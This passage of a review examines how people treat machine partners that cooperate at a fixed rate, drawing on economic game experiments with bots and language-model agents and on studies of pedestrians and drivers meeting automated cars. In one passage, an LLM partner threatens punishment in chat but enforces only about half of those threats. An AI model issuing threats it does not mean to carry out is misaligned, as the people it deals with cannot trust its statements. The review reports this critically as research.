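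| Chance of another round | Average length of a game | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimizer | Optimizer's own first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 rounds | 41% | 26% | 10% | always defects |
| 55% | 2.2 rounds | 53% | 30% | 8% | always defects |
| 85% | 6.7 rounds | 77% | 65% | 57% | always cooperates |

The imitator gives the best measure of the machine penalty because it behaved much like people. The penalty was between 11 and 23 points and did not shrink with experience. The estimated trends imply that it grew from about 12 points in the first game to about 18 in the tenth, but this growth was only marginally significant.

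In the longest games, the optimizer always cooperated in the first round, which people did not always do with each other. People still cooperated with it 20 percentage points less often than with a human. People earned an average of 87 points a round against the optimizer, which earned 56.

In the two groups with shorter games, the optimizer never cooperated, even when the person did, so it was in effect a fixed-rate partner with q = 0. More than half of people cooperated with it at the start of their first game, but hardly any did by the tenth, after roughly 20 rounds in total. Cooperation with human partners also declined in these groups but remained much higher.

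### Groups that see only the total

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* describes an experiment in which labelling a bot as a human or an AI made no detectable difference. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, and the researchers told each group that the bot was either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. The bot put in everything, put in nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

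Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People contributed an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens when the bot was labeled as an AI, and a statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The result held when the researchers excluded the 44 people who had doubted what they were told about their group.

The bot's strategy made no significant difference either, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to how a bot behaves and ignore the fact that it is a bot. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had contributed what. For each extra token in the others' average contribution, people gave about 0.14 tokens more in the next round. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33 tokens, which would add only about 5 tokens to a person's next contribution.

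After the group game, participants made one choice in a prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be a member of their group. People who had contributed more were more likely to cooperate. The bot's earlier label again made no difference, so a single AI in a group did not noticeably change how people treated a group member afterwards.

The number of machines in a group may affect how much people cooperate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* contrasts its result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found a machine penalty in groups where people thought all their partners were machines. Cooperation rose when people could punish their partners, but the penalty disappeared only when they could also reward them.

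### Which partners had a fixed rate

These experiments say more about how people treat machines than about how they respond to a fixed rate over time.

| Experiment | How the machine partner chose | Fixed rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | At random, at the human rate for that game | Yes, but for one game only |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | The same | Yes, but for one game only |
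| Bazazi and colleagues | At random, cooperating half the time | Yes, but with a "new" partner each round |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | Gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group | Yes for the first two |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Acted as a human would | Unclear in repeated games |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Learned during the game | No |
| Blonski and colleagues | Copied human reactions, or used a strategy it had learned | Only the optimizer in shorter games, at 0% |

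None of these experiments had people play a long two-player game with a partner that cooperated at the same intermediate rate whether it was labeled an AI or a human. O'Grady's comes closer, in which men exploited the fixed partner equally under both labels unless it sent a note. The recent studies that found a machine penalty in repeated games used partners that could respond to the player, so their findings may not apply to an agent that people can exploit without retaliation.

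### What could explain the differences

People may cooperate less with a machine because they don't expect it to retaliate. This would explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found this penalty only in repeated games, but it fits the other results poorly. Karpus and colleagues found a penalty in single rounds, where nobody can retaliate. In the experiment with S++, people showed no clear penalty in round 1, when the most rounds remained in which a partner could retaliate. Retaliation also matters much more in longer games, yet Blonski and colleagues found a penalty with the imitator of 11 points in games that averaged 6.7 rounds, compared with 15 points in games that averaged 1.7.

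Another possible explanation is that a machine has no use for its points. In most of these experiments, nobody received the machine's earnings, and von Schenk and colleagues' estimates suggest that people then feel almost no guilt about being ahead. If this fully explained the penalty, it should disappear when someone receives the earnings. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, but these participants still exploited the AI in the trust game. In the snowdrift game, cooperation was higher than in their earlier experiment, but it was also higher in a version that didn't mention an institution. The researchers ran both versions during the COVID-19 pandemic and think the pandemic may have made people more cautious and more willing to cooperate.

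An institution may still seem too remote to feel guilty about. Karpus and colleagues cite experiments in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its payoff determined another person's earnings. The agent in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment represented a person, which may be why people treated it like a human in single rounds. But people still exploited it more in repeated games, so having a human beneficiary does not always protect a machine from exploitation.

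People may also think that a machine's cooperation deserves less in return. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people reward each other for giving up something they could have taken, while a machine only does what it was built or trained to do. This reasoning applies most strongly to a fixed-rate agent, whose cooperation depends on a random number. It also fits the opposite effects that the fixed partner's note had in O'Grady's experiment.

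Most of the machine partners in these experiments could only choose a move. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat with an AI partner and found that communication was the main influence on how much people cooperated with it.

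## Experiments with AI partners that talk

An AI partner that can chat can promise to cooperate or warn people not to defect. To find out what difference this makes, Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment with 234 people at two British university laboratories between March and June 2026. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, and the seven games totalled 30 rounds.

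Three of the four groups played GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The model started every game with no memory of earlier ones. One group could not chat with it, a second could chat for three minutes before the first round of each game, and a third could chat for two minutes before every round. The fourth group played other participants and could chat for 40 seconds before every round.

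| Partner and chat | People | Cooperation, first rounds | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% | 55% |
| AI, chat before each game | 72 | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The effect appeared in the first round, before the AI had made a move in that game.

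People who could chat also cooperated with the AI at least as often as with each other. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can talk, but their experiment can't show this. None of their participants played another person without chat, so the experiment didn't measure whether there was a penalty without it. The AI also cooperated in the first round of 96% to 100% of games when it could chat before every round, compared with 83% for people, so participants were partly responding to a more cooperative partner.

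Another problem is that both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the other two played in Birmingham. A difference between two sets of British students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain a gap of 8.

### An AI that rarely defected first

A person who never defected would have seen the AI cooperate in roughly 99 rounds out of 100, much like a fixed-rate partner with q close to 1. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in all but one of those. With chat, it broke down in about 30% of games, and the AI defected first in at most 13% of those.

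Defecting would have paid if the AI really had been fixed at 100%. These are a person's expected points in a game of average length, which is five rounds:

| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 185 |
| Retaliates after half of defections | 150 | 145 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 |

But the AI punished almost every defection when there was no chat, for 2.4 rounds on average. This may be why cooperation rose as people gained experience. The person and the AI both cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three. Cooperation fell in O'Grady's experiment, where the partner cooperated at a fixed rate of 90% and never punished anyone.

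The AI was more lenient when it could chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos report that only half of the threats to punish led to punishment, and they attribute this to the participants. However, the AI sent about 544 of the 558 messages that contained a threat, so the figure mostly describes the AI's behavior. Some of those threats may have concerned the next defection rather than the last one, in which case the AI wasn't bluffing. Either way, if the AI left half of all defections unpunished, a person who always defected would have lost only about 5 points a game by doing so. People still cooperated in 85% of rounds, although anyone who never defected could not find out how lenient the AI was.

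The temptation to defect was also fairly mild. Defecting on a cooperator earned 23% more than cooperating, compared with 67% more in the 5/3/1/0 game. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with a guilt weight of at least 0.19 would resist it, and about 70% of people in the model's rough distribution have a weight that high. So even a partner that cooperated unconditionally might get a good deal of cooperation in this game, if people felt as guilty towards a machine as towards a person.

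### What the strategy estimates can show

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. They assumed that each person followed one of six strategies, apart from random errors, and found the mix of strategies that made the observed choices most likely.

| Estimated strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
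|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| *Rounds that followed a defection* | *47%* | *16%* | *16%* | *29%* |

When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally with the AI and to play tit-for-tat with a person. Taken at face value, this suggests that many people would keep cooperating with an AI that sometimes defected.

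The data give this reading little support. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection help distinguish them. When the AI could chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge the problem. They treat the estimates as describing play that is consistent with a strategy, and don't claim to know what people would do if the AI defected.

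The absence of tit-for-tat towards the AI is clear (p = 0.001), but the 25-point difference in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Of the people who chatted with the AI before every round, 54% still used strategies that react to the partner's moves, compared with 80% of those who chatted with a person.

Grim trigger is especially hard to interpret. The method assigns it to 40% of people in the group without chat, yet the AI defected first in only one of that group's games. Someone who plays grim trigger has no reason to defect on a partner that hasn't defected. When these people defected, they nearly always did so first, and the method has to count that first defection as an error. Some of them may have been trying to exploit the AI and then got stuck in mutual defection.

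An agent that cooperates at a fixed rate of 80% would provide the missing evidence on whether people are playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. Only those playing tit-for-tat would respond to its defections by defecting.

Such an agent would also give people more to talk about. Anwar and Georgalos think that one chat was enough because the AI behaved so reliably that cooperation never needed repairing. They took their design from Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), who studied pairs of people in a version of the game where each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, so a partner who always tried to cooperate appeared to cooperate at a fixed rate of 90%. People cooperated 26% of the time without chat, 79% with chat before each game and 90% with chat before every round. Repeated talk may matter more when a partner sometimes defects, at least if people can believe the defections are unintended.

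### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

A steadily cooperative machine did less well in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to their partner, who was either another student or an agent built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

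Each agent had one of three personas, which differed only in a short instruction. The researchers told the "selfish" agent to care only about its own payoff and the "cooperative" agent to care about its partner's payoff and feelings as well. They told the "fair" agent to value both sides' interests but to put its own somewhat ahead of its partner's. None of the instructions specified which move to make.

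Half of the students knew whether they were playing people or machines. Among them, only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as people did:

| Persona | Agent's own play | Human cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mostly cooperated | 0.11 standard deviations lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 standard deviations lower |
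| Selfish | Mostly defected | 0.97 standard deviations lower |

The cooperative agent was in effect a fixed-rate partner with q close to 1. Students met each partner only once, so they had no reason to fear retaliation. An earlier account of the experiment, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), lists the payoffs as T = 80, R = 70, P = 40 and S = 10, and students received 0.06 yuan a point. Defecting on a cooperative agent in all ten rounds earned a student 6 yuan more than cooperating would have. The average payout was about 63 yuan.

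The fair agents sometimes broke an agreement to cooperate. If the cooperative agents never did, the published effect sizes imply that fair agents cooperated after about 90% of their agreements and selfish agents after about 30%.

The payoffs don't explain why the fair agents did better. Defecting gained a student 12 points on average with a partner that cooperated 90% of the time and 10 points with one that always cooperated, so students had slightly less to gain by defecting on the cooperative agents. Dislike of inequality doesn't explain the difference either, since it should make people more willing to cooperate with a more reliable partner.

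Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, and thought they wrote better messages than the fair agents did, but many students still defected on them.

Wang and colleagues favor an explanation based on norms. After the ten rounds, students guessed how often the other participants had cooperated and earned a bonus for a correct answer. Students who had played with fair agents guessed highest, above even those who had played with other people. Guesses were split for the cooperative agents, as some students expected others to return the agents' cooperation and some expected others to exploit it. Students' guesses predicted their own cooperation better than any other survey answer did.

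But students who played with agents never saw how anyone else treated the agents. Their guesses about others may have reflected their own behavior, so the survey doesn't show that a norm caused the cooperation. Wang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

Another possibility is that a partner that never protects its own interests doesn't seem to be playing seriously. Some people in Solomon's 1960 experiment thought much the same of a partner that always cooperated. The AI agents' perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with them better than perceived trustworthiness did, and students rated agents that broke more promises as slightly more intelligent (a correlation of 0.11).

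Wang and colleagues also found that cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The curve behind this result combines all three personas, so it may show only that people cooperated most with the fair agents, possibly for reasons other than the broken promises. To test whether occasional broken promises increase cooperation, an experiment would have to vary only how often the agent breaks its promises.

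Students agreed to cooperate with the fair agents more often than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often. These differences roughly offset each other, so overall cooperation was about the same with the agents as with other students.

The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be machines or people. In that half, cooperation with the cooperative agents was just 0.19 standard deviations below cooperation with people. Students who played people also knew that their partners might be machines, which may have made them less cooperative and narrowed the gap. The small gap therefore doesn't show that hiding the agents' identity made students treat them much better.

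### Partners that keep their commitments

*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a more favorable result for a steadily cooperative machine. Participants played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative or uncooperative partner, introduced as either an AI or a human. They could propose cooperation and commit to it before choosing.

When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of people responded cooperatively, and more than 75% kept their promise. When the partner continued to propose cooperation and keep its word, about 60% to 80% of people proposed, committed and cooperated too, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

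A partner that keeps every commitment to cooperate is again close to a fixed-rate partner with q = 1. The rate of 60% to 80% is somewhat higher than the 57% that Keiffer and Deutsch found with a silent partner that always cooperated, but the payoffs and participants were different. Cooperation with O'Grady's fixed 90% partner was still falling after round 40, so people in the six-round game may not have had time to discover that they could defect without consequences, or to become comfortable doing so.

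The contrast with the cooperative persona may come from how often the players met. In the six-round game, people kept the same partner throughout and could reasonably worry that it would stop cooperating if they broke a promise, whereas Wang and colleagues' students never met a partner twice. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and no single experiment has varied how often people meet an AI that talks and always cooperates.

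### What talk adds

Talking lets people make commitments, and Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people feel bound by what they have said, even to a machine. Most of their evidence on promise-keeping comes from the AI's messages, because few people stated a rule for how they would play. Still, people made nearly all of the 37 promises to cooperate unconditionally in chats before a game. The speaker always cooperated in the first round, and kept the promise for the whole game in 25 of the 33 cases with a full record.

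People who promise to cooperate may have meant to do so anyway. Among the human pairs, people cooperated 85% of the time after a message containing a promise and 78% after a message without one. This small difference may understate the effect of talking, since a partner's promise can also encourage cooperation from someone who makes none.

Talk can also help when nobody can retaliate. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), whom Anwar and Georgalos cite, found that communication raised cooperation with language models in single-round games. Promises, or the sense of having reached an agreement, must therefore influence people even without the threat of retaliation. The talk doesn't have to be fluent, either. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Crandall and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and a machine by letting it send prewritten messages.

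In a repeated game, an AI can also use talk to tell people what will happen if they defect. Before the first round, 96% of GPT-5.2's contributions to the chat contained a threat to punish defection, and 86% contained a promise to cooperate if the person did. People therefore didn't have to test whether the AI would notice a defection. Anwar and Georgalos's results show the effect of talking to a partner that describes itself as responsive, but they can't be used to separate the effect of the warnings from that of friendly agreement.

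A developer could not honestly give a fixed-rate agent GPT-5.2's warnings, because the agent would cooperate just as often with someone who ignored them. The agent could promise to cooperate, as Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents did, or explain that its rate never changes. O'Grady's experiment suggests that this explanation could lead people to exploit the agent more, since men exploited a fixed machine more when it had sent them such a note.

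## Observation: road users and automated cars that give way

Automated cars raise this question outside the laboratory. When one meets a pedestrian or a driver who wants the same piece of road, its software determines whether it gives way, and the company that writes the software can make giving way more or less likely. Such encounters are now routine in some American cities. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 400,000 trips a week for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

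### Why a car that always stops should teach people to go first

At a crossing, giving way is the cooperative move and going is the defection. Suppose going first costs a pedestrian no time, waiting for the car to pass costs 4 seconds, and slowing down at the same moment as the car costs 2. If neither gives way, they collide or nearly do, which is worse than any delay. This is the payoff order of a snowdrift game, and two drivers at a merge face the same one. The break-even rate then depends on how bad the pedestrian thinks it would be if neither gave way:

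| Cost to the pedestrian if neither gives way | Going first pays if the car gives way more than |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75% of the time |
| 100 seconds | 98% |
| 10,000 seconds | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 seconds (about 12 days) | 99.9998% |

A car that always stops has a stopping rate above all of these, so a pedestrian who knows that it always stops should go first every time. If the car instead drives on once in a thousand encounters, anyone in the last two rows has a reason to wait.

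In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that pedestrians can safely step in front of an automated car on a city street as long as it has room to brake. Pedestrians today usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because a driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. An automated car is neither drunk nor distracted, and it follows the law. Millard-Ball imagines city centers in 2050 where pedestrians cross at will and cars barely move. Planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or accept the change and design streets for walking.

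The argument holds only if people can recognize an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that they may not be able to while automated and human-driven cars share the road. If human drivers give way half the time and a collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds, pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until about 96% of cars are automated. Volvo announced in 2016 that it would leave its first automated cars unmarked to keep other drivers from behaving combatively.

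Millard-Ball's analysis is a prediction based on payoffs and includes no data on how people behaved. It also assumes that pedestrians can judge only by how often the car gives way, although people can often see whether a car is slowing before they step out.

### Restoring order with a small chance of not yielding

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the single choice into a series of choices, which they call sequential chicken. A pedestrian and a car approach a collision point along rows of squares. Each turn, both choose at the same time to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, and reaching the collision point together is much worse.

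The solution works backwards from the collision point. In a recent version of the model, two players who are both three squares away will crash if they choose the same speed, so each should slow down about half the time. Farther away, they still have time to choose different speeds, and each slows down less often. Once one player slows and the other doesn't, the tie is broken and the faster one goes first. Two good players nearly always break the tie in time, but Fox and colleagues show that if position is their only signal, optimal play must leave some chance of a collision.

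Camara and Fox (2022) argue in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a car that always yields would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian played optimally. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A car that occasionally doesn't yield gives pedestrians a reason to let it through.

Camara and Fox reject programming a car to hit people now and then, because it would be unethical. They suggest milder penalties that the car could use more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or coming close enough to make the person uncomfortable. In the first row of the table, for example, a penalty that a pedestrian rates at 10 seconds works only if the car refuses to give way in more than a quarter of encounters.

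### Tests with real and simulated cars

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real automated vehicle. They told 27 people that the vehicle was self-driving and would sometimes try to pass in front of them, and each person then crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters a second, the pedestrians had to take small steps, and a human passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment.

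When the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, as the model predicts, but they behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. The passenger made three emergency stops. In each case, the pedestrian later admitted to deliberately testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without a passenger there to stop the vehicle. These cases fit Millard-Ball's prediction on a very small scale, since the pedestrians walked into the vehicle's path because they knew someone would stop it.

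The vehicle's program kept no record of earlier crossings, so each person faced the same policy 20 times and could have learned to exploit it. But Soni and Fox pooled the crossings and don't report whether people grew bolder. Comparing early and late crossings would be difficult because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian had won and farther away after a loss, which would hide much of any change.

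Broaddus and colleagues compared different policies directly. In a driving simulator, 50 people met automated cars at a junction with yield signs. One kind of car always yielded, another never did, and a third used a model trained on how human drivers behave with each other. Their counts of who went first give these percentages:

| Car's policy | Driver went first when the car had right of way | Driver went first when the driver had right of way |
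|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% |
| Modeled on human drivers | 45% | 69% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% |

Right of way made a difference of 24 percentage points to who went first with the humanlike car, but little difference with the car that always yielded. Drivers may have been exploiting the always-yielding car, but when a car waits, even a driver who would have been content to let it pass can end up going first. Drivers still let the always-yielding car go first in about a quarter of all trials. Each person had only about four encounters with each kind of car, and Broaddus and colleagues don't report whether behavior changed across them or what drivers knew about the cars' policies.

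### Drivers around automated cars

The best evidence from real traffic concerns drivers who change lanes in front of a Waymo. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 such cases in recordings from Waymo's own cars with 3,172 nearby cases in which one human driver cut in on another. The median gap was 7.6 meters in front of a Waymo and 9.6 meters in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cars traveling at similar speeds.

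Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may exploit a car that they know won't contest the gap, or may simply see less risk in front of a car that brakes reliably. Their speed data suggest another explanation. Drivers who cut in on a Waymo were typically going about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with 4 km/h for those who cut in on a human. The gap in front of the Waymo was therefore growing more quickly, which makes a short gap less risky. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer in front of Waymos (9% against 14%). Waymos also keep a larger distance from the car ahead, which changes the gaps available to drivers cutting in.

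Each recording lasts nine seconds and captures one encounter, so it can't show whether a driver had learned anything from earlier ones. It also doesn't show whether the driver noticed that the car was automated. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by S. Soni, Reddy and others in which people interacting with an automated vehicle accepted smaller gaps and followed other cars more closely. The researchers attributed this to the vehicle's defensive driving.

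In surveys of 998 drivers in China and South Korea, people also reported a greater intention to bully machine drivers than human ones. The questions specified which driver was the machine, but people answered only once, and only about what they would do.

### Pedestrians are often more cautious

The evidence on pedestrians is less favorable to Millard-Ball's prediction. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) describes three earlier experiments that disguised an ordinary car as a driverless one. In two of them, people crossed much as they would in front of a normal car, and in the third they felt less comfortable. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), people waited longer before crossing when the cars were automated, which the paper attributes to unfamiliarity.

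If unfamiliarity is the reason, the caution should fade. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Zou, 2024) surveyed people before and after they crossed virtual roads with automated cars, and found that their trust in the cars rose. This is one of the few studies to measure change, but it measured attitudes, not how people crossed. How much trust affects crossing is also unclear. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes an online survey of 589 people in China in which those with more trust were more willing to cross, and a virtual reality experiment with 20 people in Leeds in which trust made no significant difference.

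Researchers often design their experiments so that people can't learn to rely on the car. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 71% of studies the car might yield or keep going. One worry behind such designs is that participants might otherwise expect the car to stop every time and step straight into the road. Most researchers think this would spoil the experiment, but Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will adapt this way.

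People also make room for machines without being forced to. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that bystanders regularly clear a path for robots in public spaces and adapt to their movements. It also describes stand-offs in which a self-driving car keeps stopping and starting and nobody can tell who is going first. People learn little from a car that is trying to give way if they can't tell that it is.

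### Robotaxis that give way less

Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, Bindley (2025) writes in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. The company now wants them to be "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management. Ludwick said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco.

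It isn't clear that people had learned to exploit the cars, or that this forced Waymo to respond. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick's explanation doesn't mention exploitation, and an overly hesitant car would hold up traffic even if nobody exploited it.

An Austin driver gives the clearest description of exploitation. She told InsideEVs (*Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*) that she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. This is only one person's account, but she recognizes the cars and describes a habit, neither of which the traffic recordings can show.

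Others have found that they can't count on a Waymo to stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes an engineering professor in the city who saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Whether or not Waymo intended it, creeping forward works much like the mild penalty that Camara and Fox propose.

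Researchers could compare how people behaved before and after Waymo's cars became more assertive. So far, the reports contain only anecdotes, and Waymo has not said how often its cars yielded before or after the change.

### Why the rate is hard to study on the road

No published study appears to follow the same people as they adapt to a yielding rate they know. Traffic records can't easily show how people adapt, because how often an automated car yields depends partly on what pedestrians do. Suppose a car stops for everyone who steps into the road and for half of those who wait at the curb. In a neighborhood where 20% of pedestrians step out, it gives way in 60% of encounters, and in one where 60% step out, it gives way in 80%. A researcher who compared the two would find bolder pedestrians where cars yielded more, and might conclude that the yielding had made them bold, although the cars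 ran the same program in both.

An automated car that gives way follows a fixed policy, but its rate of cooperation isn't fixed, because it responds to what a person does during an encounter. It treats someone who pushed in front of it yesterday no differently today. In a laboratory game, this would mean that a player faces no retaliation in later rounds.

To separate cause from effect, a company would have to randomly vary how often its cars yield, for instance by introducing a software update first in randomly chosen districts. It could then record how often people step out before the car has begun to slow. But it could do this only where yielding and not yielding are both safe and legal, such as when another driver wants to merge, and not at a crosswalk where the law requires cars to stop. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), a California law due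 to take effect in July 2026 makes operating companies liable for their cars' traffic violations.

Experimenters can test a wider range of stopping rates in virtual reality. Camara and Fox found that people who met a virtual car put a very high value on avoiding a collision, whereas people who walked towards each other in a laboratory valued it at only about 3 seconds of time. An experimenter could therefore assign people to virtual cars that stop in 50%, 90% or 100% of encounters, tell half of them the rate, and bring them back over several weeks.
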